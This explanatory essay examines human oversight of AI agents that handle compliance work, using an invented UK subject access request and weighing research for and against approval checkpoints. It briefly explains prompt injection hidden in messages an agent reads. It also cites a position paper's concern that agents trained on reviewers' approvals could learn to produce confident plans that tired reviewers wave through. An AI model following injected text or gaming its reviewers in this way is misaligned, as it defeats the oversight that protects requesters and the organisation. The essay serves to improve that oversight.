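# Human control of AI-assisted compliance work: read-only access, approval steps, specialist review and activity logs

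## A subject access request handled with an AI agent

Compliance work is the work an organisation does because a law or a regulator requires it. A bank must check who its customers are, and nearly any organisation that holds information about people must find a person's information and supply a copy when that person asks for it. Much of this work is searching and reading records, and organisations have begun to give parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as search, databases or email. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, uses a similar definition. According to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO also cautions that agents may have the same faults as the language models they use, such as invented facts and bias.

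The records are often sensitive and the agent works fast, so organisations put controls on it. A common design has four: the agent can read data but not change them, a person approves its search before it runs, a specialist checks its output, and a log records every action. Engineers call this design human-in-the-loop because the process cannot pass certain points until a person has decided. People disagree about whether those making the decisions control the outcome or only appear to, and the answer depends on details of the work that a general description leaves out.

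### The request

In this invented but ordinary case, Helen Prosser ran the dispatch desk of a British distribution firm for six years and left after a grievance against her line manager. On 12 January she emails the firm to ask for all the personal data it holds about her. The firm's mail archive and chat system hold 50,000 messages that might contain such data, either because she wrote or received them or because colleagues may have discussed her in them. According to an advisory in the National Law Review, employees in a grievance or dispute are among the people who most often send such requests.

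Her email is a subject access request, a person's legal request for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) gives her this right. Under the ICO's *Right of access* (2025), the regulator's guidance, she does not have to use the term, cite any law or give a reason. She can also expect the firm to explain why it uses her data, how long it keeps them, where they came from and who has received them. The firm is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. It remains the controller whatever software it uses.

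### Why the firm wants an agent

The firm must reply without undue delay, and at the latest by the end of 12 February, one month after the request arrived. The ICO's *A guide to subject access* allows up to two further months for a complex request, provided the firm explains the extension to her within the first month. A large volume of material does not automatically make a request complex. One person reading 50,000 messages at one a minute would need about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks. To finish within the month, the firm would need six people on the task for most of it. *Subject Access Requests* (2026), a 4 December article by the law firm Ashfords, describes tools that vendors market as completing the whole first review of a request without a person reading any documents.

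Requests have also become more frequent and longer, partly because people now write them with AI. Ashfords reports a "huge increase" over the past twelve months in the number of people doing so, and Osborne Clarke's newsletter *GDPR for HR* (2025) described an "explosion" of AI-generated requests a year ago. Both are law firms that sell advice on the problem, and Ashfords gives no figures. But *Using AI to write information requests* also reports an increase, and its publisher, National Highways, is a public body that runs motorways and doesn't sell such advice.

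It is harder to tell how much of the growth is due to AI. The National Law Review advisory also attributes it to greater public awareness of data rights and simpler online routes for making requests, and Ropes & Gray's *Ctrl+C, Ctrl+Comply* adds publicity from court cases. Given and Hong (2026), in *No human in the loop?*, foresee further work when a requester pastes the organisation's reply back into the chatbot, which produces another broad request or complaint.

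### The ICO's guidance of 11 November 2026

Suppose Prosser used a chatbot to write her request. In a four-page email, she cites a Californian statute and a court judgment that does not exist, repeats her complaint about her manager, and demands the login records for her account and a list of the search terms the firm intends to use. The ICO's guidance, *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), does not relax the existing rules, so the firm must treat her request like any other. The ICO likens AI to a spell checker or grammar tool. The test is whether she is clearly asking for her own information, and the nonexistent judgment does not affect it.

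The ICO asks organisations to watch for false details. A chatbot may invent a contact address, so the firm should compare any address in the request with the one on file. Fraudsters may also use AI to forge identity documents or letters of authority. An organisation that suspects a letter is forged should directly contact the person whose data is requested.

If the request is difficult, the firm can still ask Prosser to clarify it, take extra time if it is complex, or refuse it if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The use of AI does not by itself justify any of these steps. Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026) explain in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests* that length and repetition do not necessarily make a request complex, and that an organisation may refuse only on objective evidence, for example that the person keeps sending the same request or clearly intends to harass it. The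 login records may well be Prosser's personal data, but the firm need not search every technical log for data about her. Her complaint about the manager goes to whoever handles complaints.

Prosser demanded the search terms, which are among the search parameters. These are the systems, people, dates, names and terms that determine what a search covers. The firm sets them, even where an AI-written request prescribes its own, and the ICO recommends that it document the choice, as the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Guidance on AI-Assisted Data Subject Access Requests* notes. Prosser's request gives her no right to see them, because search methodologies fall outside such a request, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Issues Guidance on AI-Assisted Data Subject Access Requests*. She will receive what the firm found but will have no easy way of knowing what it missed. Unless she complains, only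 people who work for the firm will be in a position to judge the search.

### From intake to record

The one-month deadline usually runs from when anyone in the organisation receives a request, including by phone or social media. At intake, the agent monitors the mailbox, identifies Prosser's email as a subject access request, enters the date and deadline in a register and drafts an acknowledgement. The firm's privacy manager confirms the classification and takes charge of the case. The agent then compares her email and postal addresses with the personnel file, and the privacy manager decides whether to ask for proof of identity. Both addresses match, so he does not ask. The ICO wants organisations to request formal documents only where necessary, and an unnecessary request would delay her answer because the month does not begin until the proof arrives.

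The search need only be reasonable and proportionate, but someone must next decide what that means for this request. The agent looks up which systems hold data on former staff and proposes searching the personnel file, the mail archive and the chat system, including the mailboxes of Prosser, her manager, two personnel officers and five colleagues. The search would cover her first day through the day of the request and use the terms "Prosser", "Helen", "Hels" and "HP". The privacy manager removes "HP" because it would return every message about the office printers. He does not know that during the grievance two of her colleagues referred to her only as "the situation downstairs", which none of the terms will match.

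He can also ask Prosser whether she wants everything or mainly the papers on her grievance. According to Edwin Coe's *The rise of the complex DSAR*, the statutory basis for pausing the clock while he waits for her answer dates from 5 February 2026. Under the ICO's detailed guidance, if he asks on 13 January and she answers on 18 January, the deadline moves by five days to 17 February. Under the ICO's shorter guide, the clock restarts a day later. She may reply that she wants everything, and the firm cannot make her narrow the request.

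Once the privacy manager has approved the parameters, the agent runs the search. A person has little to do at this stage except help with any system the agent cannot open. Recall is the share of all relevant records that the search finds, and precision is the share of the records found that are relevant. Suppose 3,000 of the 50,000 messages contain Prosser's personal data, and the search returns 4,000 messages, of which 2,400 contain it. Recall is then 80 per cent (2,400 of 3,000) and precision is 60 per cent (2,400 of 4,000). The 1,600 irrelevant messages take time to read, but the 600 missed ones are a more serious problem because nobody will look at them at a later stage.

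At the review stage, the agent reads the 4,000 messages and sorts them into those that contain Prosser's personal data, those that do not, and those to which an exemption might apply, such as confidential legal advice or records of the firm's negotiations with her. A specialist in data protection law then checks the sorting. Prosser's name in the copy line does not make the content of an email her personal data. In an example the ICO gives, an employer finds 2,000 emails that an employee was only copied into. The employer may tell the employee this and disclose the name and address that appear in the emails, without supplying each one. However, if one of the emails contains a sentence about the employee, the employer must supply that email. Exemptions can be harder to judge. Ashfords observes that deciding whether litigation privilege protects the papers of an internal investigation into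 a workplace dispute requires careful judgement and a detailed understanding of the circumstances.

Redaction removes what the requester should not see. A message about Prosser may also describe a colleague's illness, and the firm need not reveal information about another person unless that person has consented or disclosure without consent is reasonable. The agent marks proposed redactions on copies of the messages, and the specialist accepts or changes them. Some records are easy to find but laborious to redact. A spreadsheet of all staff sickness absences, one of Ashfords' examples, may contain only one row about the requester.

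The agent drafts the covering letter, but a person always releases the package. The privacy manager checks the address, sends the files encrypted and sends the code separately, which is one of the methods the ICO suggests. The final stage is keeping a record. The National Law Review advisory recommends noting what the organisation searched, what it left out and why, and the ICO suggests that organisations could also keep copies of what they supplied and withheld.

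In litigation disclosure, freedom-of-information requests and money-laundering checks, someone also sets the limits of a search, sorts a large number of records and must be able to account for the result.

### Where the four controls sit

Read-only access is permission to retrieve data but not to change, delete or send them. It applies to the firm's own systems from scoping onwards, while the agent keeps its drafts and marked-up copies in a separate workspace. This protects the firm's records from alteration. Under the Data Protection Act, anyone who amends requested information to prevent its disclosure commits an offence. An agent that tidied a mailbox would presumably not be trying to prevent disclosure, but the firm could no longer show what it had held when Prosser wrote. The restriction also limits the harm from prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material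 it reads as instructions. Outsiders wrote some of the 50,000 messages, and any of those could contain such text. Read-only access applies the rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its current task needs.

The approval step comes between scoping and search. The agent stops there until a named person approves, changes or rejects the search it proposes. That person checks that the search is wide enough to find the data Prosser has a right to see, but not so wide that it exposes colleagues' unrelated correspondence to the agent and gives the specialist irrelevant messages, such as printer complaints, to review. Designers can add more approval steps, such as one for each mailbox, but asking people to approve too often can cause approval fatigue, a decline in their attention.

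In specialist review, someone trained in the relevant law or records checks the agent's output before anyone uses it. Here the specialist must finish checking the sorting and the redactions before release, to prevent wrong disclosures or omissions. Ashfords treats human review as essential because an AI tool may put documents in the wrong category, overlook relevant data, leave in other people's information or let exempt material through. The specialist can correct such mistakes in the 4,000 messages that the search returned, but not in the 600 that it missed. For the check to work, the specialist must also resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

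The ICO described similar controls in a call for evidence on AI agents, which it opened on 8 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator named least-privilege access, limits on tool use and human approval for high-risk actions as emerging ways to manage agents. The ICO also suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions.

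The activity log records, in time order, what the agent and the people supervising it did from intake to release. Unlike the other controls, it does not stop a mistake as it happens, but it allows the firm to reconstruct each action later. If Prosser complains in May that a message she remembers is not in the package, the firm will need the log to find out whether the search missed it or the specialist withheld it.

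## The case for keeping people at fixed decision points

People who favour this design argue that a compliance team cannot read everything with equal care, so it should spend its time on the decisions where a mistake would do most harm. In Prosser's case, the agent searches and sorts, and people make a handful of decisions that call for legal judgement or authority to act on the firm's behalf, such as where to search and what to withhold.

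Supporters also want the firm to set these points in advance. An agent that chose when to consult someone would do so only when it detected a problem, and it might not notice that it had misread a request. At a fixed point, it has to stop whether or not it has detected a problem. Fixed points also let the firm assign a named person to each decision, give that person time and training, and check afterwards who approved what.

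Without an agent, a careful expert would seldom read every message. Prosser's request would take six people most of a month to read through, and they would also get tired and miss things. A firm that could not spare six people would probably search fewer mailboxes instead. On this argument, a supervised agent may give Prosser a more thorough answer than an unaided team.

### Experts as architects

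On 18 November 2026 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a privacy and data policy think tank, made this case in a report called *AI for Compliance*. According to Hunton, the law firm to which CIPL belongs, the report proposes a "human as architect" model, in which experts set the objectives, parameters and acceptable level of risk, and validate the results. The organisation remains fully accountable for the outcome, however much of the work it automates. CIPL also wants tools that encourage professionals to challenge the AI's output.

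CIPL sets out six stages of autonomy, from human execution to full automation. It advises organisations to begin with low-risk, high-volume tasks and to automate further as their governance, their data and their staff's understanding of AI improve. Its examples of repetitive work that AI could help standardise include subject access requests, risk assessments and supplier checks. CIPL still expects the future of compliance to be a partnership between people and AI.

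The word "architect" leaves open how often the expert decides. Prosser's former employer could have its privacy manager approve the search for every request, or have him write standing rules for all requests from former staff and check a sample of the results each month. Both arrangements fit CIPL's description, but under standing rules, perhaps nobody at the firm would ever look at the search for Prosser's data.

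CIPL acknowledges the risks of automation bias and of model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time. It also acknowledges that people may be unable to find out why a model produced a particular result, and that a detailed activity log can conflict with legal privilege. If the specialist withholds a lawyer's email and records exactly why, the entry may reveal part of the advice that the firm is entitled to keep confidential. CIPL plans workshops in 2027 on further remedies, including better human-in-the-loop controls.

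The report draws on CIPL's research, interviews with its member companies and two workshops hosted with Meta's Trust, Transparency and Control Labs (TTC Labs). The idea of people as architects was already prominent at the Dublin workshop in April, according to CIPL's *AI for Compliance Design Jam* (2026). Participants in the project came from technology, banking and finance, pharmaceuticals, the car industry, retail and academia. Most of them work for the kind of organisation that answers access requests, and few would have been there to speak for the people who make them.

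CIPL and its co-host also have an interest in the conclusion. Hunton and more than 85 member companies help fund CIPL, according to CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025). Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and uses AI to fill in documents for them, according to its *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). The broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta intended to automate 90 per cent of its assessment work. Meta objected that NPR had mischaracterised its plans and that it was not replacing human reviews, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. These interests do not refute CIPL's argument, but its report is better evidence of what companies want to do than of how well it works.

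### Matching the approval to the action

CIPL's stages describe how far an organisation has automated its work. But some actions within a single task are riskier than others, and an organisation can require more human involvement in those. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for agents that help financial firms investigate security incidents. The last column of the table applies these tiers to Prosser's request.

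| Tier | Typical actions | What the agent needs before it proceeds | Nearest step in Prosser's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up, sorting or summarising information | Nothing | Finding out which systems hold data on former staff |
| 2 | Actions of medium impact, reversible containment of a threat, drafting a notice to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature | Drafting the covering letter |
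| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, affect customers or bind the organisation under regulation | Explicit approval by a named person, with a recorded reason | Sending the package |

In one example, someone who appears to be impersonating a client emails a bank to request a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71 out of 1. It recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. The bank could reverse both steps, but the medium severity and limited confidence put the case in Tier 2, so the agent stops until an analyst countersigns.

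Fatouros and colleagues also require at least Tier 2 review when the system stores an analyst's correction to the agent for later use, because the correction will influence other cases. Suppose the specialist reviewing Prosser's messages tells the agent that an email copied to the firm's lawyer is privileged. That may be right for that email but wrong as a general rule, and the agent could then withhold material from everyone who makes a request.

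The tiers save attention only if each action goes to the right one. The main agent chooses the tier based on the type of action, its severity, the agent's confidence and whether the action is reversible, and it logs its reasons. An agent that is confident and wrong could therefore bypass the person who would have caught the mistake. Fatouros and colleagues propose to test the routing against scenarios with known answers and to require a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The architecture is still a design, and they have not yet run this test or the others they propose.

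Their tiers would also treat the search for Prosser's data differently from the common design. Retrieving data within set limits is a Tier 1 action, so the agent could run the search without asking anyone. This makes sense in security work, because an analyst can easily repeat a search. The firm could repeat its search too, but it would have no reason to if nobody realised that 600 messages were missing. A firm that adopts tiers for access requests therefore has to consider how likely anyone is to notice a mistake, as well as how easily they could reverse it.

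### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government takes a similar position in its framework for organisations that use AI agents, launched on 22 January 2026. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it is the first framework to give enterprises a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed it, asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also asks them to define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must give approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

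The framework is voluntary. According to Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks*, organisations that follow it assess an agent before deployment by the scope of its actions, whether they can reverse those actions and how much autonomy it has. Fatouros and colleagues use similar criteria to assign tiers. Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework* quotes the framework on responsibility: "While agents may act autonomously, human responsibility continues to apply."

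IMDA recognises that checkpoints may fail. It warns that more capable agents may increase automation bias, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI*. It therefore recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring in addition to approvals, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. By October 2026 Singapore's government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks because agents had become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

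### Results from practice

The most detailed account of such a design in use comes from Zafin, a Canadian company that makes software for banks. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 requests for new features in two of the company's products. Zafin's agents, running on its own AIOS platform, did much of the work.

The platform has review gates when a request arrives, when the agent has made a plan and when it has a result. At each gate a reviewer can send the work back. If an agent finds something ambiguous partway through a step, it can also ask a person, and work on the request pauses until someone answers. Each agent has its own identity in the staff directory and only the access its role requires. The platform logs each agent's actions and keeps the plan, a transcript of each step and the test results as proof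 of work.

Developers estimated how much effort the agents had saved on each request, and team leaders checked the estimates. The average saving was 38 per cent for a complex pricing system, 76 per cent for a simpler product made up mostly of user interfaces, and 53 per cent overall. People intervened to steer, clarify or correct the work an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two. Daya and colleagues conclude that Zafin gained capacity without giving up control.

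The estimates are plausible, but all six authors work for Zafin and have a stake in the result. Nobody did the same tasks without the agents for comparison. The study counted how often people intervened, which does not show whether they intervened when they should have, and it did not measure the quality of the finished software. Developers can also run tests to see whether a new feature works, but Prosser's former employer has no test for whether her package is complete.

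As the volume of work grows beyond what reviewers can handle, Daya and colleagues propose to rely on repeated evaluations against fixed sets of test cases. A person would then supervise the agent's general performance instead of reviewing and approving each item. This again raises the question of how often an architect has to decide.

The evidence on access requests themselves is mostly about what organisations want. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2026) surveyed people at its annual data and digital forum. Of those who answered, 19 per cent said their organisation used generative AI for access requests or data review, 11 per cent said it was testing it and 41 per cent said it did not use it at all. The time needed to review large volumes of data was the biggest difficulty for 57 per cent.

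Arthur Cox also asked professionals what would make them most comfortable with letting AI do a first review. Guidance from a regulator came first at 36 per cent, followed by human oversight and legal sign-off at 32 per cent and a transparent audit trail at 25 per cent. Only 7 per cent chose control over what data the AI processes, which would include read-only access and least privilege. The firm advises on such projects and did not publish the number of respondents. The figures show that professionals find oversight reassuring, but not that oversight catches errors.

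A customer may also be able to take the person out of the process by changing the settings. MineOS sells software for handling privacy requests, including an agent that edits and redacts structured records. According to MineOS's *Mira AI eDiscovery Agent*, the agent can run when a staff member clicks a button to compile the report. That person can then compare the original records with the edited ones before sending anything. Under a setting called Autopilot, the agent runs without the click. According to *Autopilot Overview*, the software collects the data, replies to the requester and closes the request.

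Autopilot accepts only workflows with no manual tasks, pauses if a request is flagged for human attention, and hands the request back to staff after three failed attempts. MineOS advises customers to keep handling requests manually if they want to choose the sources for each one, as the firm does for Prosser's. But a customer can assign every eligible request to Autopilot automatically, so one decision by an administrator replaces a decision on each request.

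The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the redaction agent fails, the software puts the unredacted data in the report and displays an error message. Someone who previews the report can catch this. Autopilot does not wait for a preview, so another person's details could reach the requester unless a different check stops them.

### What the design assumes about reviewers

Supporters of fixed decision points rely on reviewers to notice mistakes and be able to correct them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this standard, an approval step has little value if it never changes a harmful outcome.

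Gaube and colleagues separate a task from its oversight. In Prosser's case, the task is finding and preparing her data, and the privacy manager and the specialist oversee it. Both check one request as it proceeds, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many cases and changing the system in response. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The specialist might correct an error in Prosser's package without knowing that the agent makes the same error in every request. Someone at the firm has to compare results across requests to discover that.

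Reviewers must first have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. The privacy manager can see the search terms the agent proposes, but not the messages those terms will miss. The specialist has the messages the search returned, but must find the few that the agent sorted wrongly among thousands it may have sorted correctly. Interpreting the messages takes legal knowledge, for instance to tell whether a manager's note records confidential legal advice or only mentions a lawyer.

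Reviewers must then be able to act. They need the authority to reject the agent's work, even when the deadline is close and a rejection will delay the reply. They also need tools to correct it. In MineOS's product, a reviewer who finds a bad redaction cannot edit that record directly and has to change the agent's instructions and run the agent again. Finally, they need time. At one message a minute, the specialist would take about 67 hours to check the 4,000 messages in Prosser's case. If the firm allowed two days of seven and a half hours, the specialist would have less than 14 seconds for each message.

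Dividing the work among several reviewers can also make it unclear who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found this risk in the hiring case, which had two designated overseers. Prosser's former employer also has two, a specialist and a privacy manager. The specialist may assume that the privacy manager made sure the search was wide enough, while he assumes that the specialist would notice if anything important were missing.

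The framework offers no evidence that reviewers usually meet these conditions for effective oversight. Experiments on approval steps and automation bias are relevant to several of them. Reviewers also need to keep their expertise over time, but an expert who hands routine work to an agent gets less practice at it. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, and they call for deliberate investment in training. A specialist who has never sorted a mailbox by hand may find it harder to tell when an agent has sorted one badly.

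## The case that human checkpoints give false assurance

Several legal scholars and social scientists doubt that human checkpoints work, even if organisations give reviewers the information, time and authority that supporters of fixed decision points expect. They argue that people often cannot do the review required. They also argue that an ineffective checkpoint itself causes harm, because managers and regulators stop questioning a system when a person approves its work, and blame that person when the system fails.

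### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents on risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

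Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does. Another fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", as a Washington State law does for facial recognition.

Green's first finding is that the evidence does not support these policies. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get round because, by the letter of the law, nominal human involvement is enough. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and in most of the research he reviews they override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for instance, often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Green reports one exception, in Allegheny County,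 Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight. Reviewers are generally expected to understand the algorithm and to avoid relying on it too heavily, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

He wrote about governments but considers much of the analysis relevant to other organisations. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether police will arrest a defendant again. The specialist in Prosser's case can check more easily, because anyone can open a message and see whether it is about her. The privacy manager's position is closer to the judge's, because in approving the search terms he accepts a prediction that they will find her data, and he cannot check that from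 the list.

Green's second finding is that human oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Prosser's former employer could fall into the same contradiction if it claimed both the full time saving and a full check of every message, since the agent saves the specialist time only where the specialist accepts its sorting without redoing the work.

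Green proposes that government agencies justify both an algorithm and its human oversight in writing before adopting them, rather than remove the person or give up algorithms. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, and Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. The agency would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the practitioners who would use it. Finally, it would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology.

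A private firm has no city council to approve its plans, but it could follow the rest of the proposal. Finding messages that name Prosser takes little discretion compared with deciding whether an exemption applies, so the firm could justify giving the agent a larger role in the search than in the exemption decisions. It would need evidence that its privacy manager can recognise an inadequate search. It would also have to justify letting an agent read her colleagues' correspondence at all, because her approval of the search terms doesn't settle that.

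### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame from the people who choose a system to those who operate it. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

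One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish traces the accident further back, to the designers of the control room and to managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

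If Prosser complains that the firm left out messages about "the situation downstairs", the activity log will show that the privacy manager approved the search terms. It is less likely to record who designed an approval screen that lists terms without any messages, or who decided how many requests the privacy manager should handle in a week. The firm is legally responsible as controller, but it may still treat the omission as the privacy manager's mistake.

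Some of that blame would be fair. The privacy manager knew about the grievance and knew which mailboxes and dates the search covered when he approved it. He could have asked the personnel officers whether people had used other names for Prosser. But he could not have learned from the screen that the search would miss 600 messages, and he had no particular reason to suspect that phrase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, under which responsibility belongs to someone who both understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. The manager could influence the search, but he did not understand what it would miss.

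Elish says moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. Her example of a failure without one is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A missing email is unlikely to make the news, so the firm would have time to investigate the causes. But it would be investigating its own choice of software, and may find it easier to blame the person who gave the approval. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the person in the loop often has no control over the causes of such failures, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

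### What the person is there to do

Whether the privacy manager failed depends partly on what the firm wanted him to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often require a person to be involved without deciding what they want that person to do. The three law professors disagree about the merits of automation and take no position on whether people or algorithms should make decisions.

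"Humans in the Loop" calls a common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly, adds a person who handles them well, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. It may instead have the weaknesses of both, for example when a reviewer slows the process down but still defers to the machine.

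Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles, which can overlap. The last column of the table applies them to Prosser's request.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors and bias, or adapt a result to unusual circumstances | The specialist restores a message that the agent wrongly sorted as irrelevant |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff finish the search by hand after the agent breaks down |
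| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | The specialist explains why the firm withheld an email |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Someone reads Prosser's grievance papers instead of leaving them to software |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | The privacy manager puts his name to the search |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something about the risk | The firm cites the approval step in its privacy policy |
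| Friction | Slow the process down | The agent waits until the privacy manager is back at his desk |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | The firm keeps a reviewer's post that it could have cut |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | The privacy manager rings Prosser to ask what she wants |

Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision needs only to understand how the system reached it. A "liability sponge", who is there only to absorb blame, needs no power. If a law does not name the role, nobody can design the job properly or tell whether the person is doing it well. Crootof and colleagues criticise the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for this, because its oversight requirement seemed to mix correcting errors with protecting dignity. Lawmakers who do not want to choose a role could at least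 require the designer or user of a system to state one.

If the firm's policy says only that "a person approves every search", the privacy manager could be asked to approve searches for almost any of these reasons. To correct a search, he would need to see a sample of the messages it did not return. To answer for it fairly, he would need enough information and time to make a real decision. If he is there only to slow the agent down or to show that the firm has a procedure, clicking "approve" is enough. Prosser would probably assume he is there to correct mistakes.

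### A fault of design or a human limit

Supporters can accept most of these criticisms and still defend checkpoints. Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and that some oversight may be beyond human ability, but they argue for better design. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) likewise advises that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on how organisations carry it out. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) summarises the conditions in an earlier EDPS report, which include the authority to override a system without fear of repercussions.

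There is some evidence that human review helps. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no person had reviewed them, compared with 44 per cent when someone had. Reviewers may have received different cases, but the gap is large. Review was still unreliable, since nearly half of the accusations that passed it were false. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with several agents spotted agents' mistakes that made up between 8 and 18 per cent of all the errors the team corrected, though the person rarely made the fix. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made scientific sense. The privacy manager contributed in a similar way when he removed "HP" from the search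 because he knew what the letters meant in that office.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires, so a reviewer who starts well may get worse. They also describe a feedback loop that could arise if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent. Tired reviewers would then teach it to produce confident plans that are easy to approve without careful checking. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier research, and they inferred the risk of this loop without measuring it.

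Yet most of their remedies are changes to the design of the review process. Reviewers would record their own opinion before seeing the agent's, so the privacy manager would write his own list of search terms first. Managers would plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Nobody who benefits from an approval would be allowed to give it, which might rule out the privacy manager, since he is also responsible for meeting the deadline. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools alone will not solve the problem, because explanations demand the same attention that fatigue reduces, and no interface can make up for an exhausting workload.

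In the last of three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. This is evidence against relying on a clearer display alone, but the study does not show whether more time, more expertise or different information would have helped.

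Green says it is an open empirical question whether better design would help, but he sees reason for doubt because organisations usually adopt an algorithm that does some part of a job better than people, and then ask people to check that same part. To find out whether reviewers miss errors because of poor design or human limits, researchers would have to improve reviewers' conditions one at a time and see whether the reviewers caught more known errors. They would also need to include some error-free work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a suitable set of five AI-written plans, three with one plausible error each and two with none.

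The firm could run a small version of this test on an old request for which staff had read every message. It would show the privacy manager several proposed searches, some sound, one without the line manager's mailbox and one without a nickname that colleagues had used. If he noticed the missing mailbox but not the missing nickname, the firm would repeat the test with different gaps and add a sample of the messages that each search had failed to return. If he then found the missing names, the original screen would be at fault. If he still overlooked them with the messages in front of him and plenty of time, the firm should not rely on him to catch that kind of omission. He might also succeed only by reading so many messages that the agent no longer saved any work, and better training would not necessarily fix that.

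Both sides could accept such a test, but they disagree about what an organisation should do before it has one. Green would presume that oversight does not work and keep the algorithm out of use until the organisation had shown otherwise. CIPL would let the organisation start with low-risk tasks and automate further from there.

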